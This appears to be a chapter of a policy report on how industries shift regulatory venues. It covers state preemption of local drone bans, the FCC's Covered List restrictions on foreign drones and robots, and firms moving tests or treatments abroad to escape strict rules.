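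Exporters had defeated the national bans at the WTO, but farming hardly changed. In 2015 the EU gave national governments a broader right to impose similar bans on growing approved GMOs, for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that a crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and several regions used it that year. European farmers have since grown only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal.

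Foreign approval rules also limit what companies can do with a favourable American decision. USDA deregulated an insect-resistant maize from Syngenta, a Swiss company, in 2010, and American farmers began planting it before China had approved it. From late 2013 China rejected shipments containing traces of it. American farmers sued Syngenta over the fall in maize prices, and the company agreed to settle for about $1.5 billion.

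American grain traders do not always want lighter regulation. The National Grain and Feed Association complained that the 2020 rule gave buyers too little information and could disrupt trade, because an exporter cannot easily reassure a foreign government about a plant that no American agency has reviewed. In its 2026 request for information, USDA asks how a new framework would affect trade.

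## How did the drone industry use state governments to cancel local bans?

Many of the American governments that restricted drones were cities and counties, which get their powers from their states. Drone companies could therefore ask the states to override them, an option Syngenta did not have when China restricted its maize. The industry's trade associations lobbied state legislatures to take away some of these local powers, and by 2019, 16 states had fully or partly stopped local governments from regulating drones.

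### What can a city regulate?

Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exclusive authority over flight safety and the efficient use of airspace. According to the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), this authority applies at every altitude, so a city can't set flight paths or license drone pilots, even if it copies the federal rules. States and cities can generally make rules on privacy, land use, trespass and nuisance, as long as drones can still reasonably use the airspace. A city could probably ban low flights over schools and parks to protect privacy, but it probably couldn't ban all flights over the city. It can also decide where drones take off and land.

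Delivery companies have extra protection. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state and local laws that significantly affect the prices, routes or services of a federally authorised air carrier. A rule that a city can enforce against a hobbyist may therefore be invalid against Amazon.

Newton, a city near Boston, went beyond these limits in December 2016. It required owners to register their drones with the city and prohibited flights beyond the operator's sight. Operators also needed the landowner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private property, and the city's permission to fly at any height over public land. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged these four provisions.

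In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young struck down all four provisions that Singer challenged. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so the permission requirements meant that nobody could fly one anywhere in Newton without someone's consent. Young held that this amounted to a ban on drones, which conflicted with Congress's instruction to the FAA to integrate them into the national airspace. But he rejected Singer's argument that federal law left cities no role. Newton's ban on using drones for surveillance, which Singer had not challenged, stayed in force, and the city was free to rewrite the rest. Rupprecht Law, a drone law practice, notes that Newton appealed and then dropped the appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

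The main drone trade association, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), had filed a brief in the case. But lawsuits could defeat bans only one city at a time, and each city could try again with a narrower rule. A state law could cancel every local drone rule in the state at once, including privacy rules that federal law allows.

Arizona passed a law overriding local drone rules in 2016. The town of Paradise Valley had recently required commercial operators to notify it before flying, and supporters of companies such as Amazon had objected. Phoenix and Glendale were considering rules of their own. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the bill's sponsor, John Kavanagh, said its main purpose was to sideline local laws.

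### Counting bans, lobbyists and state laws

Yue and Wang tested whether cases like Arizona's formed a pattern. They studied four trade associations: AUVSI, the Drone Manufacturers Alliance, the Small UAV Coalition and the Unmanned Autonomous Vehicle Systems Association. They counted the lobbyists these associations hired in each of the 50 states each year from 2013 to 2019, which gave them 350 state-years of data.

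Researchers counted 797 local bans in 27 states. Most prohibited flights over particular places, such as parks, schools or private property, and only a few cities banned drones completely. The researchers scored state laws from 0 to 2 according to how much local authority the laws removed. Florida's 2017 law scored 1 because cities could still punish people who used drones for voyeurism or harassment. Utah's 2017 law scored 2 because it barred any local rule on the private use of drones.

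States with many bans differ in other ways from states with few, and a simple comparison could mistake the effect of those differences for the effect of the bans. Yue and Wang therefore weighted their data, counting some state-years more heavily than others so that the number of bans no longer correlated with a chosen background characteristic. That characteristic was the share of days with winds above 35 miles per hour, because wind makes drones crash and crashes lead to bans. West Hollywood, for example, restricted drones in 2016 after one hit power lines on a windy day and cut off electricity to hundreds of homes. For the link between lobbying and state laws, the characteristic was the number of events for model-aircraft hobbyists.

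The associations hired more lobbyists in states that had more local bans the year before, and states with more lobbyists were more likely to overrule their cities. The associations also held fewer local conferences and educational events where there were more bans, as one would expect if they were moving their effort from cities to state governments.

Three conditions seemed to strengthen the lobbying response to local bans. The table shows the estimated change in a state's number of drone lobbyists as local bans rose from zero to five.

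| Condition | Where it was strong | Where it was weak | Significant when tested with the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state voted more Republican than the places with bans | +0.3 | −0.05 | Yes |
| The state had overruled cities on e-cigarettes or the sharing economy | +0.1 | −0.05 | Yes |
| The associations had many members in the state, and in other states that had overruled cities on drones | +0.4 | −0.2 | No |

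The associations therefore seem to have learned from how a state had treated local rules on other industries. The evidence that they learned from drone companies in other states is much weaker, because that effect disappeared when Yue and Wang included all three conditions in one model.

The effects are small in absolute terms. Each additional local ban was associated with about 0.01 more lobbyists, so roughly 100 bans would correspond to one extra lobbyist. Yue and Wang describe this as a 19.61% increase over the average, but the average is tiny because the associations never lobbied in 36 states. Their percentage implies an average of about 0.05 lobbyists per state each year. The unweighted averages they publish suggest at least 0.25, which would make the increase about 4%. One more lobbyist raised a state's score for overruling cities by 0.04 on the two-point scale, which is 45% of the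 average score of 0.09.

### Did the bans cause the lobbying?

Weighting the data to balance windy days does little to support a causal claim. Weighting removes bias when it balances something that affects both bans and lobbying, such as a state's politics. Yue and Wang chose wind because it affects bans but has no direct effect on lobbying. That would be a good reason to use wind in a different method, instrumental variables, which tests whether lobbying rises when wind causes more bans. Balancing wind leaves the other differences between states in place.

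The causal claim therefore depends mostly on the study's other precautions. Yue and Wang compared each state with itself over time and adjusted for factors such as anti-drone protests, campaign contributions and the number of drone companies. They calculated that their conclusion would fail only if hidden bias accounted for at least 44% of the estimated effect of bans on lobbying. But when they used a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts, the basic link between bans and lobbyists was no longer statistically significant. In that model, bans still had a larger effect where state and local politics differed.

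Yue and Wang's count of 797 bans includes every town in any county that had a ban. *Making Rules* (Werfelman 2017) reports that researchers at Bard College found only 135 localities with drone rules of any kind in March 2017, although they did not claim to have found them all. Yue and Wang got similar results when they counted only county bans.

Lobbying records don't show which bills the lobbyists worked on. The associations may also have sent lobbyists to states where legislators already planned to overrule cities, in which case the lobbyists would have had less influence on the laws. Yue and Wang partly guarded against this by comparing state laws with the previous year's lobbying, but lobbyists often arrive well before a vote. The study is good evidence that bans, lobbyists and state preemption tended to occur together, and Kavanagh's explanation of the Arizona bill fits that pattern,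 but the study doesn't show how many of the 16 states would have acted anyway.

### When does the strategy fail?

By 2020, more than 90% of states had cancelled local rules on ride-hailing, but only 13% of the states with fracking had cancelled local rules on that industry, which grew rapidly at about the same time. Yue and Wang attribute the difference to public opinion. Passengers and drivers liked ride-hailing, and its opponents were taxi companies that many people regarded as a privileged interest. Fracking's opponents were environmental campaigners, helped by films such as the documentary *Gasland*.

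Drones fall between the two, with 16 of 50 states by 2019. In a 2017 Pew survey, 54% of Americans disapproved of drone flights near homes. Popularity probably matters for the reason Yue and Wang give. But the fracking figure understates that industry's success because it counts only new statutes. In 2016, for example, Colorado's Supreme Court struck down two cities' fracking restrictions because they conflicted with existing state law.

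The drone industry's strategy failed in Colorado in 2026. A Senate bill would have barred local governments from regulating the ownership or operation of drones, except for their own drones and take-offs and landings on their own property. The Colorado General Assembly's *State & Local Unmanned Aircraft Regulation* (2026) records that a committee adopted 12 amendments on 25 February and then killed the bill by five votes to two. The Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities and towns, had campaigned against it. Democrats controlled the legislature and governed many of the state's cities, so the partisan gap between state and city governments, which Yue and Wang found important, was small. By August, Wheat Ridge was considering a ban on drones over most public spaces, according to TechSpot's *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city* (2026).

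Arizona extended its 2016 law to delivery drones in June 2026. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2875* (2026), cities can still require land-use approval for a delivery site in or within 150 feet of a residential zone. They generally can't refuse a permit for a site elsewhere, although they keep some power over sites near airports.

Most recent state drone laws have aims other than canceling local bans. *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (Klein and Williams, 2026) counts 23 states that enacted drone laws in the first half of 2026. These laws mainly created no-fly zones around places such as schools and prisons, let police disable dangerous drones, or limited government purchases of foreign models. A state that takes power from its cities can therefore impose its own restrictions.

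### Cities turn to launch sites

Delivery drones have given cities a new reason to act, because neighbours have complained about noise, surveillance and harm to wildlife. Amazon had 16 active drone sites in October 2026 and planned to serve 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Cities can do little about the noise directly. Bender (2026), in *Limitations on regulating drones at the local level*, explains that the Supreme Court gave the federal government control of aircraft noise in 1973, and that this control probably covers drones.

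Some cities have therefore turned to land use, since even the FAA accepts that they can decide where drones take off and land. *For Drone Deliveries in Flight* (Kaye, 2026) reports that Westborough, Massachusetts, and North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, have moved to restrict or prohibit launch sites. In October, the city council in Portland, Oregon, put a possible moratorium on commercial drone facilities on its agenda, and Amazon suspended plans for a site at a warehouse there. The council then voted unanimously to consider the moratorium. Oregon is one of the 16 states that had overruled local drone rules by 2019, so Portland can't regulate the flights themselves and is using its power over buildings and land to limit them.

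The industry could ask states to close this route too, as Arizona has partly done. Legislators are already willing to override local land-use decisions for other reasons. *State preemption laws are changing the land use landscape* (Kushner, 2026) cites a National Association of Counties count of more than 500 bills in 40 states with clauses that would limit counties' authority over land use.

States have also begun to resist the federal government. Delivery companies need FAA waivers to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, and the FAA plans a general rule that would let certified operators make these flights without a waiver. In September 2026, 15 states and a Texas county sued the FAA, arguing that it had not properly assessed the rule's environmental effects (Shepardson, 2026, *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules*). One of the states was Michigan,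 which had earlier stopped its own cities from regulating drones.

### One rule or many?

The industry mainly argues that companies can't reasonably follow a patchwork of local rules. A delivery drone may cross several towns in a few minutes, and its operator would have to know the rules in each. In a white paper quoted by DroneXL (2023), AUVSI also argues that local rules must not interfere with federal control of aviation safety. AI companies now make a similar complaint about state AI laws.

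The Colorado Municipal League's *SB26-024* (2026) replies that nobody has demonstrated a problem with a patchwork of local rules. It argues that cities do not regulate flight paths but do need drone rules to manage parks, public events and wildlife. It adds that residents usually ask for more safeguards.

The league's claim about flight paths is not true of the whole country. Bard's researchers found that 67 of the 135 localities restricted drones in public spaces, and thought many local rules appeared to intrude on the FAA's authority. But companies can already challenge those rules in federal court, as Singer did. State preemption goes further because it also cancels rules that hardly affect flight. Paradise Valley had made it a crime to use a drone to film people in their backyards without permission. Arizona's 2016 bill would originally have created a similar crime, but a legislator had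 that provision removed, arguing that people have no expectation of privacy outdoors. The state therefore canceled the different local rules on backyard filming without adopting a specific rule of its own.

The argument against a patchwork of local rules is strong for altitudes and routes, where a single flight can cross many boundaries, but weak for launch sites. Each site is in one place, and companies that build warehouses already have to follow local planning rules. Yue and Wang (2023), in *Disruptive Technologies and Local Regulations*, warn that companies can also use state preemption to escape prudent rules or to stop cities from making any.

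Some members of Congress have instead proposed dividing authority by height. The Drone Federalism Act, a bipartisan bill discussed in the Heritage Foundation's *Cooperative Federalism and Low-Altitude Drone Operations*, would stop federal law from automatically overriding reasonable local limits on when, where and how drones fly below 200 feet. Cities could then deal with the flights that disturb residents most, but they would also control airspace that every delivery drone must enter to land or lower a parcel.

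## How did the US telecommunications regulator come to bar foreign drones?

While cities and states argued over where drones could fly, the federal government was trying to get Americans to fly fewer Chinese ones. Its main target was DJI, a Shenzhen company that makes more drones than any other. From 2017 officials used procurement, export-control, investment and forced-labour law against DJI, but American farmers, police forces and hobbyists kept buying its products. Because drones emit radio signals, companies can't import or sell a model without approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones.

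### What the earlier measures missed

| Measure | Legal regime | What it restricted | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army order (2017), acts of Congress (2019 and 2023) | Government procurement | Purchases by the military, later by all federal agencies | Private purchases |
| Entity List (2020) | Export control | Supply of American goods and technology to DJI | DJI's sales to Americans |
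| Treasury investment ban (2021) | Sanctions | American trading in DJI's listed shares | Very little changed, because DJI had no listed shares |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (2022) | Government procurement | Defense Department contracts with DJI | Private purchases |
| Customs detentions (2024) | Forced-labour law | Shipments that customs officers held | Sales of drones already in the country or released by customs |
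| Commerce Department supply-chain rules (2025) | Security review of foreign technology | Nothing, because the administration halted the work | All sales |

DJI still has more than half of the American commercial drone market, according to *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Most of the measures didn't restrict ordinary sales. BIS put DJI on the Entity List in December 2020 for enabling human rights abuses in China through high-technology surveillance. Americans then needed a licence to supply DJI with parts or software that the export rules covered. But the Entity List doesn't apply to imports, so American shops could still sell DJI drones.

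The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 affected ordinary sales, but only one shipment at a time. It presumes that anything made even partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, unless the importer proves otherwise. In October 2024 DJI said customs officers were holding some of its drones under this law, and denied that it used forced labour or bought materials from Xinjiang. Some models became hard to find in American shops. But the government's main worry was spying, and customs officers could not use this law to hold a drone whose supply chain had no forced labour.

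The Defense Department put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, and DJI sued two years later. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, report that the list bars the department from contracting with these companies, and that a wider ban on buying their products through third parties begins in 2027. A district judge upheld DJI's listing in 2025, but an appeals court in Washington sent the case back on 14 August 2026. The court rejected most of DJI's arguments, including a claim that the department denied it due process, but found no public explanation of why the department thought DJI contributed to China's defence industry.

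The district judge may now examine the classified record, so DJI could lose again on evidence the public can't see. DJI told Xinhua that it is not a military company and has condemned the use of its drones in combat. Even if DJI wins, the FCC's ban will remain, because it rests on a different statute and security finding.

### A blacklist designed for telephone networks

The FCC's Covered List comes from a 2019 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. Congress wanted to stop telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei and other suppliers that it considered a security risk. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped approving listed equipment. This turned a condition on subsidies into a market-access rule, because suppliers could no longer sell new models of listed equipment to anyone in the United States.

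The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) explains that Congress or a national security agency, rather than the FCC, decides which equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and the FCC must then update its list of such equipment. In its defence act for 2025, Congress told a national security agency to decide by 23 December 2025 whether equipment from DJI and Autel Robotics, another Chinese drone maker, posed such a risk. If no agency met the deadline, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway. New DJI products could therefore be banned without any agency reviewing them, and DJI publicly urged officials to start the review.

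On 21 December a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination that all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, not just those from DJI and Autel, could enable "persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations over U.S. territory". FCC staff added the drones and components to the Covered List the next day. A new drone made in Switzerland or Taiwan now faced the same ban as one made in Shenzhen. The listing also covered other communications and video equipment from DJI and Autel, so DJI could not get approval for new handheld cameras either.

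Models the FCC had already approved stayed on sale, and owners could keep flying them, according to its consumer fact sheet (FCC, 2025). But the FCC later revoked some recent approvals for DJI and Autel products without announcing which devices were affected, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*.

In January 2026, DJI asked the FCC to reconsider the listing, and in February it asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn it. DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026) argues that the FCC exceeded its statutory authority, failed to follow required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The government replied in March that the court had no jurisdiction yet, because DJI's request to the FCC was still pending and only FCC staff, not the commissioners, had acted. DJI opposed dismissal in April.

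If the government is right about jurisdiction, the FCC can postpone a lawsuit by not ruling on an appeal from a staff decision. Wiley notes that the commissioners have no particular obligation to act on such an appeal. The FCC also maintains that it had no choice once it received the security determination, so DJI has to challenge a finding that the FCC did not make.

### The exemptions and the 65% test

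The December listing was so broad that it covered drones the US military had already approved for its own use. On 7 January 2026, after a new determination from the Defense Department, the FCC exempted drones and components on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list, which have passed its security tests, and "domestic end products", a category from government purchasing rules. Both exemptions last until the end of 2026.

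To qualify as a domestic end product, a drone generally must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. A drone assembled in Texas from Chinese motors, batteries and cameras would probably not qualify. Neither would one that an American company designs at home but builds in Mexico, because the place of design doesn't count (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

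The FCC exempted toy drones in June. In July it extended the two January exemptions to 1 January 2028. Other manufacturers can ask the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval", but they must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

### Why the FCC and not the Commerce Department?

The Commerce Department had a legal power better suited to the problem. A 2019 executive order lets it block dealings in information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. The department's supply-chain office, part of BIS, used this power to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology. In January 2025 the office began work on a similar rule for drones, but the second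 Trump administration halted it.

Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) connects the change to the departure of many senior BIS staff. It also reports speculation among lawyers that the office took too long because it tried to write narrow rules. The FCC instead banned whole categories and left companies to ask for exceptions. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) had already described the Covered List as a replacement for the Commerce Department's rules.

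This was venue shifting inside the executive branch, and it changed which products the government could restrict. The Commerce Department can act only where there is a link to a foreign adversary, but the FCC's new listings also cover products from allied countries. The FCC's power over products depends mostly on their radio emissions, while the Commerce Department can also restrict software and services. This limits the FCC little in practice, because nearly all modern electronic devices emit radio signals, including many that have little to do with telecommunications.

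*Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the Covered List fast, flexible and hard to undo in court, which helps explain its appeal to security officials. But its legal basis is uncertain. According to Law360, a House committee on competition with China wrote in August that the FCC was exploring "the outer limits of its authority" and that Congress still needed to close a gap in the law. If a court finds that the FCC has exceeded its authority, the job of restricting foreign drones could return to the Commerce Department.

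### DJI drones under other names

Before the December listing, drones that closely resembled DJI's were on sale in the United States under unfamiliar brands. The SkyRover X1, for instance, looks much like the DJI Mini 4 Pro. In July 2026 the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) named eight companies that the agency suspected of selling copied or relabelled equipment. Seven sold drones or drone parts, and the eighth, Xtra, sold cameras.

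Much of the FCC's evidence came from news sites, Reddit discussions and videos comparing the products. It had stronger evidence in its own files, where three of the companies had applied for approval with documents that referred to a company named in the defence act or still carried its branding. The FCC had also sent questions to all eight companies, and none had responded as required.

If DJI did make these products, whether it broke the rules depends partly on when the FCC approved them. Before December 2025, DJI's products were not on the Covered List, so the FCC could approve them under any brand if the application was truthful. The companies could keep selling those models after the listing, which stopped only new approvals. Such sales would be avoision, because they comply with the listing but keep DJI technology on the market under names that buyers and officials might not recognise.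 Getting a new approval for a disguised DJI drone after the listing would be evasion. The defence act also covers DJI's subsidiaries, affiliates and partners, including companies that license its technology.

In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to stop imports and sales of an approved product without revoking the approval, so people who already owned one could keep using it. It first used this power in June 2026, against equipment it had put on the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. The ban took effect on 16 July, ten days after its official publication, because the FCC feared that importers would use a longer notice period to rush in more shipments.

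On 17 July the FCC proposed a similar ban on previously approved equipment from the eight companies suspected of relabelling and from XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones. It proposed to include XAG because the company's drones were foreign-made and therefore on the Covered List. It did not accuse XAG of selling DJI products.

XAG had asked for more time to answer two of the FCC's questions, saying that Chinese export controls might cover the information and that it needed a ruling from the Chinese commerce ministry. The FCC replied that a foreign government's prohibition was no excuse. In July it temporarily suspended the codes that all nine companies need to get new approvals. The proposal to ban their existing products remained open for comment until 23 September, according to the FCC's *Comment Sought on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026).

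The exemption for American drones gave companies another way to evade the ban. On 21 July the FCC began proceedings to revoke two approvals it had recently given to Odyssey Robot, a company it accused of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

### When is a drone "military-grade"?

On the same day, the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of approved foreign drones with certain capabilities, whoever made them. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 3 August. *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026) lists seven features, any one of which would make a drone or component "military-grade". The table lists the FCC's reasons alongside some ordinary uses.

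| Feature | Military use or threat, according to the FCC | Common civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight of at least 55 pounds | Carrying weapons or heavy sensors | Crop spraying, cargo |
| Ability to spray pesticides and similar substances | Chemical or biological attack | Crop spraying |
| Thermal camera | Targeting and surveillance at night | Finding missing people, fighting fires |
| LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser | Mapping terrain and finding hidden structures | Surveying land, avoiding obstacles |
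| Docking station | Surveillance around the clock | Inspecting industrial sites |
| Special design for carrying a defence article | Precision strikes, electronic warfare | None |
| Ability to fly in a coordinated swarm | Overwhelming air defences | Light shows |

The LiDAR test would affect popular consumer drones. TechRadar's *The FCC could start banning DJI drones that have previously been approved* gives the example of the DJI Mini 5 Pro, which weighs about 250 grams and uses LiDAR to avoid obstacles. The law firm Pillsbury calls the definition extremely broad and warns that it could cover purely commercial devices.

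A company usually responds to a rule like this by redesigning its product, as software firms did when they shortened their encryption keys. DJI would find that difficult because a version of the drone without LiDAR would be a new variant, which needs a new approval, and the Covered List prevents DJI from getting one.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, supported a ban based on capability. It argued that foreign adversaries make most of these drones and could use them for spying or sabotage, although it accepted that not every heavy drone is a threat. An oil-industry association, a public-safety drone group and a commercial drone association asked for more time to respond, but the FCC refused on 28 August. Comments closed on 2 September, when the ban was still a proposal.

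### From drones to robots

The FCC soon used the list for products other than drones. In March 2026 it added foreign-produced home routers. The security agencies cited Volt Typhoon, which the US government attributes to China, and other hacking campaigns that had exploited weaknesses in routers. In July the FCC added power inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. The agencies feared that an adversary could use connected inverters to disrupt the power supply.

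The FCC added "advanced robotic devices" at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster, the category broadly covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, have sensors and a network connection, run on software that may include AI models, and can navigate at least partly by themselves. The listing excludes drones, connected vehicles, medical devices, underwater vehicles and fixed industrial robots. As with drones, previously approved models can stay on sale. In October the FCC granted its first waiver allowing hardware changes to one of these models.

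The robot listing restricts an AI product, and the FCC's authority again comes from the robot's radio signals. The agencies based the listing on supply-chain vulnerability and cybersecurity risk, without any finding about the quality or safety of the robot's AI model. A robot that qualifies as an American product can therefore avoid the listing even if its software is just as capable as a listed robot's.

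In *The FCC Covered List* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Badgi (2026) identifies the main change as a move from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign-produced technology. The FCC has also tightened the rules on named suppliers. Since 13 October it has refused to approve certain devices containing those suppliers' processors or other "logic-bearing" components, wherever the device is made. Within days it barred two products because they contained components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

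### Security or industrial policy?

A networked drone can film sensitive sites and send the data elsewhere, and its maker can change how it works through software updates. Chinese law could compel DJI, like TikTok's owner, to help the state. Dependence on Chinese parts is also a risk. After China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries for customers.

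These arguments support restrictions on Chinese drones much more strongly than restrictions on drones from allied countries. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, makes this objection on its Project DISCO site. CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's listings this year could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency also adopts its proposed rules. The group represents companies that would pay some of these costs, so it has an interest in a high figure.

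The exemptions are stronger evidence that the government is also pursuing industrial policy. The Defense Department found that drones on the Blue UAS list posed no unacceptable risk, but Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination* reports that the department gave them only a temporary exemption because the country needed its own drone industry. A manufacturer seeking conditional approval must plan to move production, even if its drones are already secure. In August the department also exempted foreign-produced inverters that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit, although eligibility for the credit doesn't show whether a hacker can control an inverter. The FCC (2026) quotes the department's reasoning that the President and Congress had decided to treat such inverters as domestic.

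The FCC openly promotes the ban's economic benefits, and said in July that more than $4 billion had gone to US-based drone and related production companies since the December listing (FCC, 2026). It did not show how much of this investment the ban caused, and the military was buying more drones at the same time. Supporters can reasonably reply that a domestic industry is a security asset in a war. The choice of law matters more if the ban is defended this way, because Congress wrote the 2019 Act to protect communications networks, not to develop an aircraft industry.

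DJI argues that the government has never produced evidence to justify the restrictions. It told Commercial UAV News that it was suing to protect its business and the American consumers who rely on its products. Its complaint about evidence seems partly justified, since the December determination describes what foreign drones could do, and the appeals court found a gap in the Pentagon's public reasons for a separate listing. But a government trying to prevent espionage can't always wait for proof, and some of its evidence may be classified. The terms of the December listing are harder to reconcile with an urgent spying threat, because they let owners keep flying the DJI drones they already had and let shops keep selling approved models.

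## Do firms leave strict jurisdictions?

DJI can't escape the FCC's ban by moving its factories to a friendlier country, because the ban covers new drones from every foreign country. Other rules, such as those on testing, are easier to avoid. A company can test its product elsewhere and still sell it in the country with the stricter rules. Firms do this fairly often, but they rarely give up a large market to avoid regulation, even after threatening to.

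The table separates four responses that people often describe as "leaving".

| Response | Rules it can escape | What the firm gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the headquarters or place of incorporation | Rules on companies based in a country | The cost of restructuring, and staff who won't move | Manus, to Singapore, 2025 |
| Move one activity | Rules on where tests, research or production take place | The cost of a second site | Uber's self-driving tests, to Arizona, 2016 |
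| Withhold a product | Rules on selling that product | Its profit in that market | Apple's AI features in the EU, 2024 |
| Threaten to leave | None, unless the government relents | Some credibility | OpenAI in the EU, 2023 |

Moving headquarters can matter even under a market-access rule. The EU's data protection regulation covers firms anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, but the country where a firm has its main European office leads its supervision. Many American technology companies chose Ireland. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold contend that the industry captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. That overstates the case, because the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, although it did so only after other European authorities required it to impose a fine.

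### When does moving pay?

Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of $50 million from customers in one country, before paying $8 million a year to comply with a new rule. Moving the regulated work abroad would cost $20 million once, and the company expects the rule to last five years. These figures are invented, and the calculations leave out interest, tax and sales in other countries. The table shows the company's total profit over the five years.

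| Choice | Rule on where work is done | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | $210 million | $210 million |
| Move the work, keep selling | $230 million | $190 million |
| Stop selling in the country | No reason to | $0 |

If the rule depends on where the company does the work, moving saves $8 million a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. In general, moving saves money if *C* × *T* > *M*, where *C* is the yearly compliance cost, *T* is the number of years the rule will last and *M* is the cost of moving.

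Under a market-access rule, the company would spend $20 million on the move and still owe $8 million a year. It can avoid the rule only by giving up its customers in that market, which saves money only if *C* > *P*, where *P* is its yearly profit there. The cost of moving doesn't affect this choice. Because the company earns $50 million a year in the market, it would leave only if compliance cost more than that. In a small country where it earned $5 million a year, the same $8 million would be enough to make it leave.

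Delay is also a burden of compliance. A permit may cost very little, but a company that waits a year for it can lose a year's lead over its competitors.

### Tests and treatments abroad

In December 2016 California told Uber that it needed a $150 permit to test self-driving cars on public roads. Permit holders also had to report crashes and each time a human driver took over. Uber refused, arguing that its cars did not count as autonomous because a person still had to supervise them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent them by truck to Arizona, which required fewer safeguards and whose governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Arizona suspended the tests and Uber closed its programme there.

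Amazon moved its drone tests to Canada and Britain because US permits were slow. The FAA approved a prototype in March 2015 after more than six months, and days later Amazon told a Senate committee that the model was already obsolete. Amazon made its first customer delivery in December 2016, near Cambridge in England. But it wanted to deliver to its American customers, and those flights had to follow FAA rules wherever the drones were tested. It got FAA certification in 2020 and began American deliveries in 2022.

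Zipline, a California company, started its drone delivery service in Rwanda in October 2016, flying blood to rural hospitals. The service required flights beyond the operator's sight, which US rules generally prohibited for commercial drones. Regulation was only part of the attraction, because Rwanda also offered a government customer and hospitals that were hard to reach by road. By 2022, when the FAA certified Zipline as an air carrier, the company had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries abroad. It had used the move to build a safety record that would have been hard to build under US rules.

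Patients can travel too, so a clinic can move a treatment abroad without losing its customers. In September 2016 *New Scientist* reported the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement, which combines the mother's nuclear DNA with a donor's egg to avoid passing on a disease. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, led the team. American clinics needed the FDA's permission to use the technique on patients, and Zhang did not have it. He said "there are no rules" in Mexico, where the team transferred the embryo to the mother after preparing it in New York.

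César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano examined Mexican law and concluded instead that the team had broken federal rules on assisted-reproduction research. If they are right, this was evasion in a country with weak enforcement rather than lawful avoidance. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States and noted that part of the work had been done in the country.

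### Do governments race to the bottom?

If firms can move, governments may weaken their rules to attract or keep them, which critics call a race to the bottom. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A race requires firms to move because of differences in regulation, and governments to write their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More commonly, domestic politics left places with different rules, and firms and people sorted themselves among those places. Where rules converged, governments had usually copied one another or agreed on a common standard.

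Firms can exploit the differences that remain. In *Laws of Attraction*, Rao, Yue and Ingram (2011) studied where Walmart put its stores. They compared 3,179 places within 25 miles of a border between a state with a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions, and a state without one. Places on either side of such a border are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference at the border probably comes from state policy.

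Walmart was more likely to propose stores on the right-to-work side of a state border, and more likely to open them despite protests. It faced little threat from unions anywhere, so Rao and colleagues think it treated the law as a sign that local politicians would not restrict large stores. Moving a few miles cost Walmart little and let it avoid the stricter state's politics while keeping many of that state's shoppers, who could drive across the border.

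Economists have also studied whether polluting industries move to countries with lax rules. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Pollution control is a small share of most firms' costs, and plants such as refineries are expensive to move.

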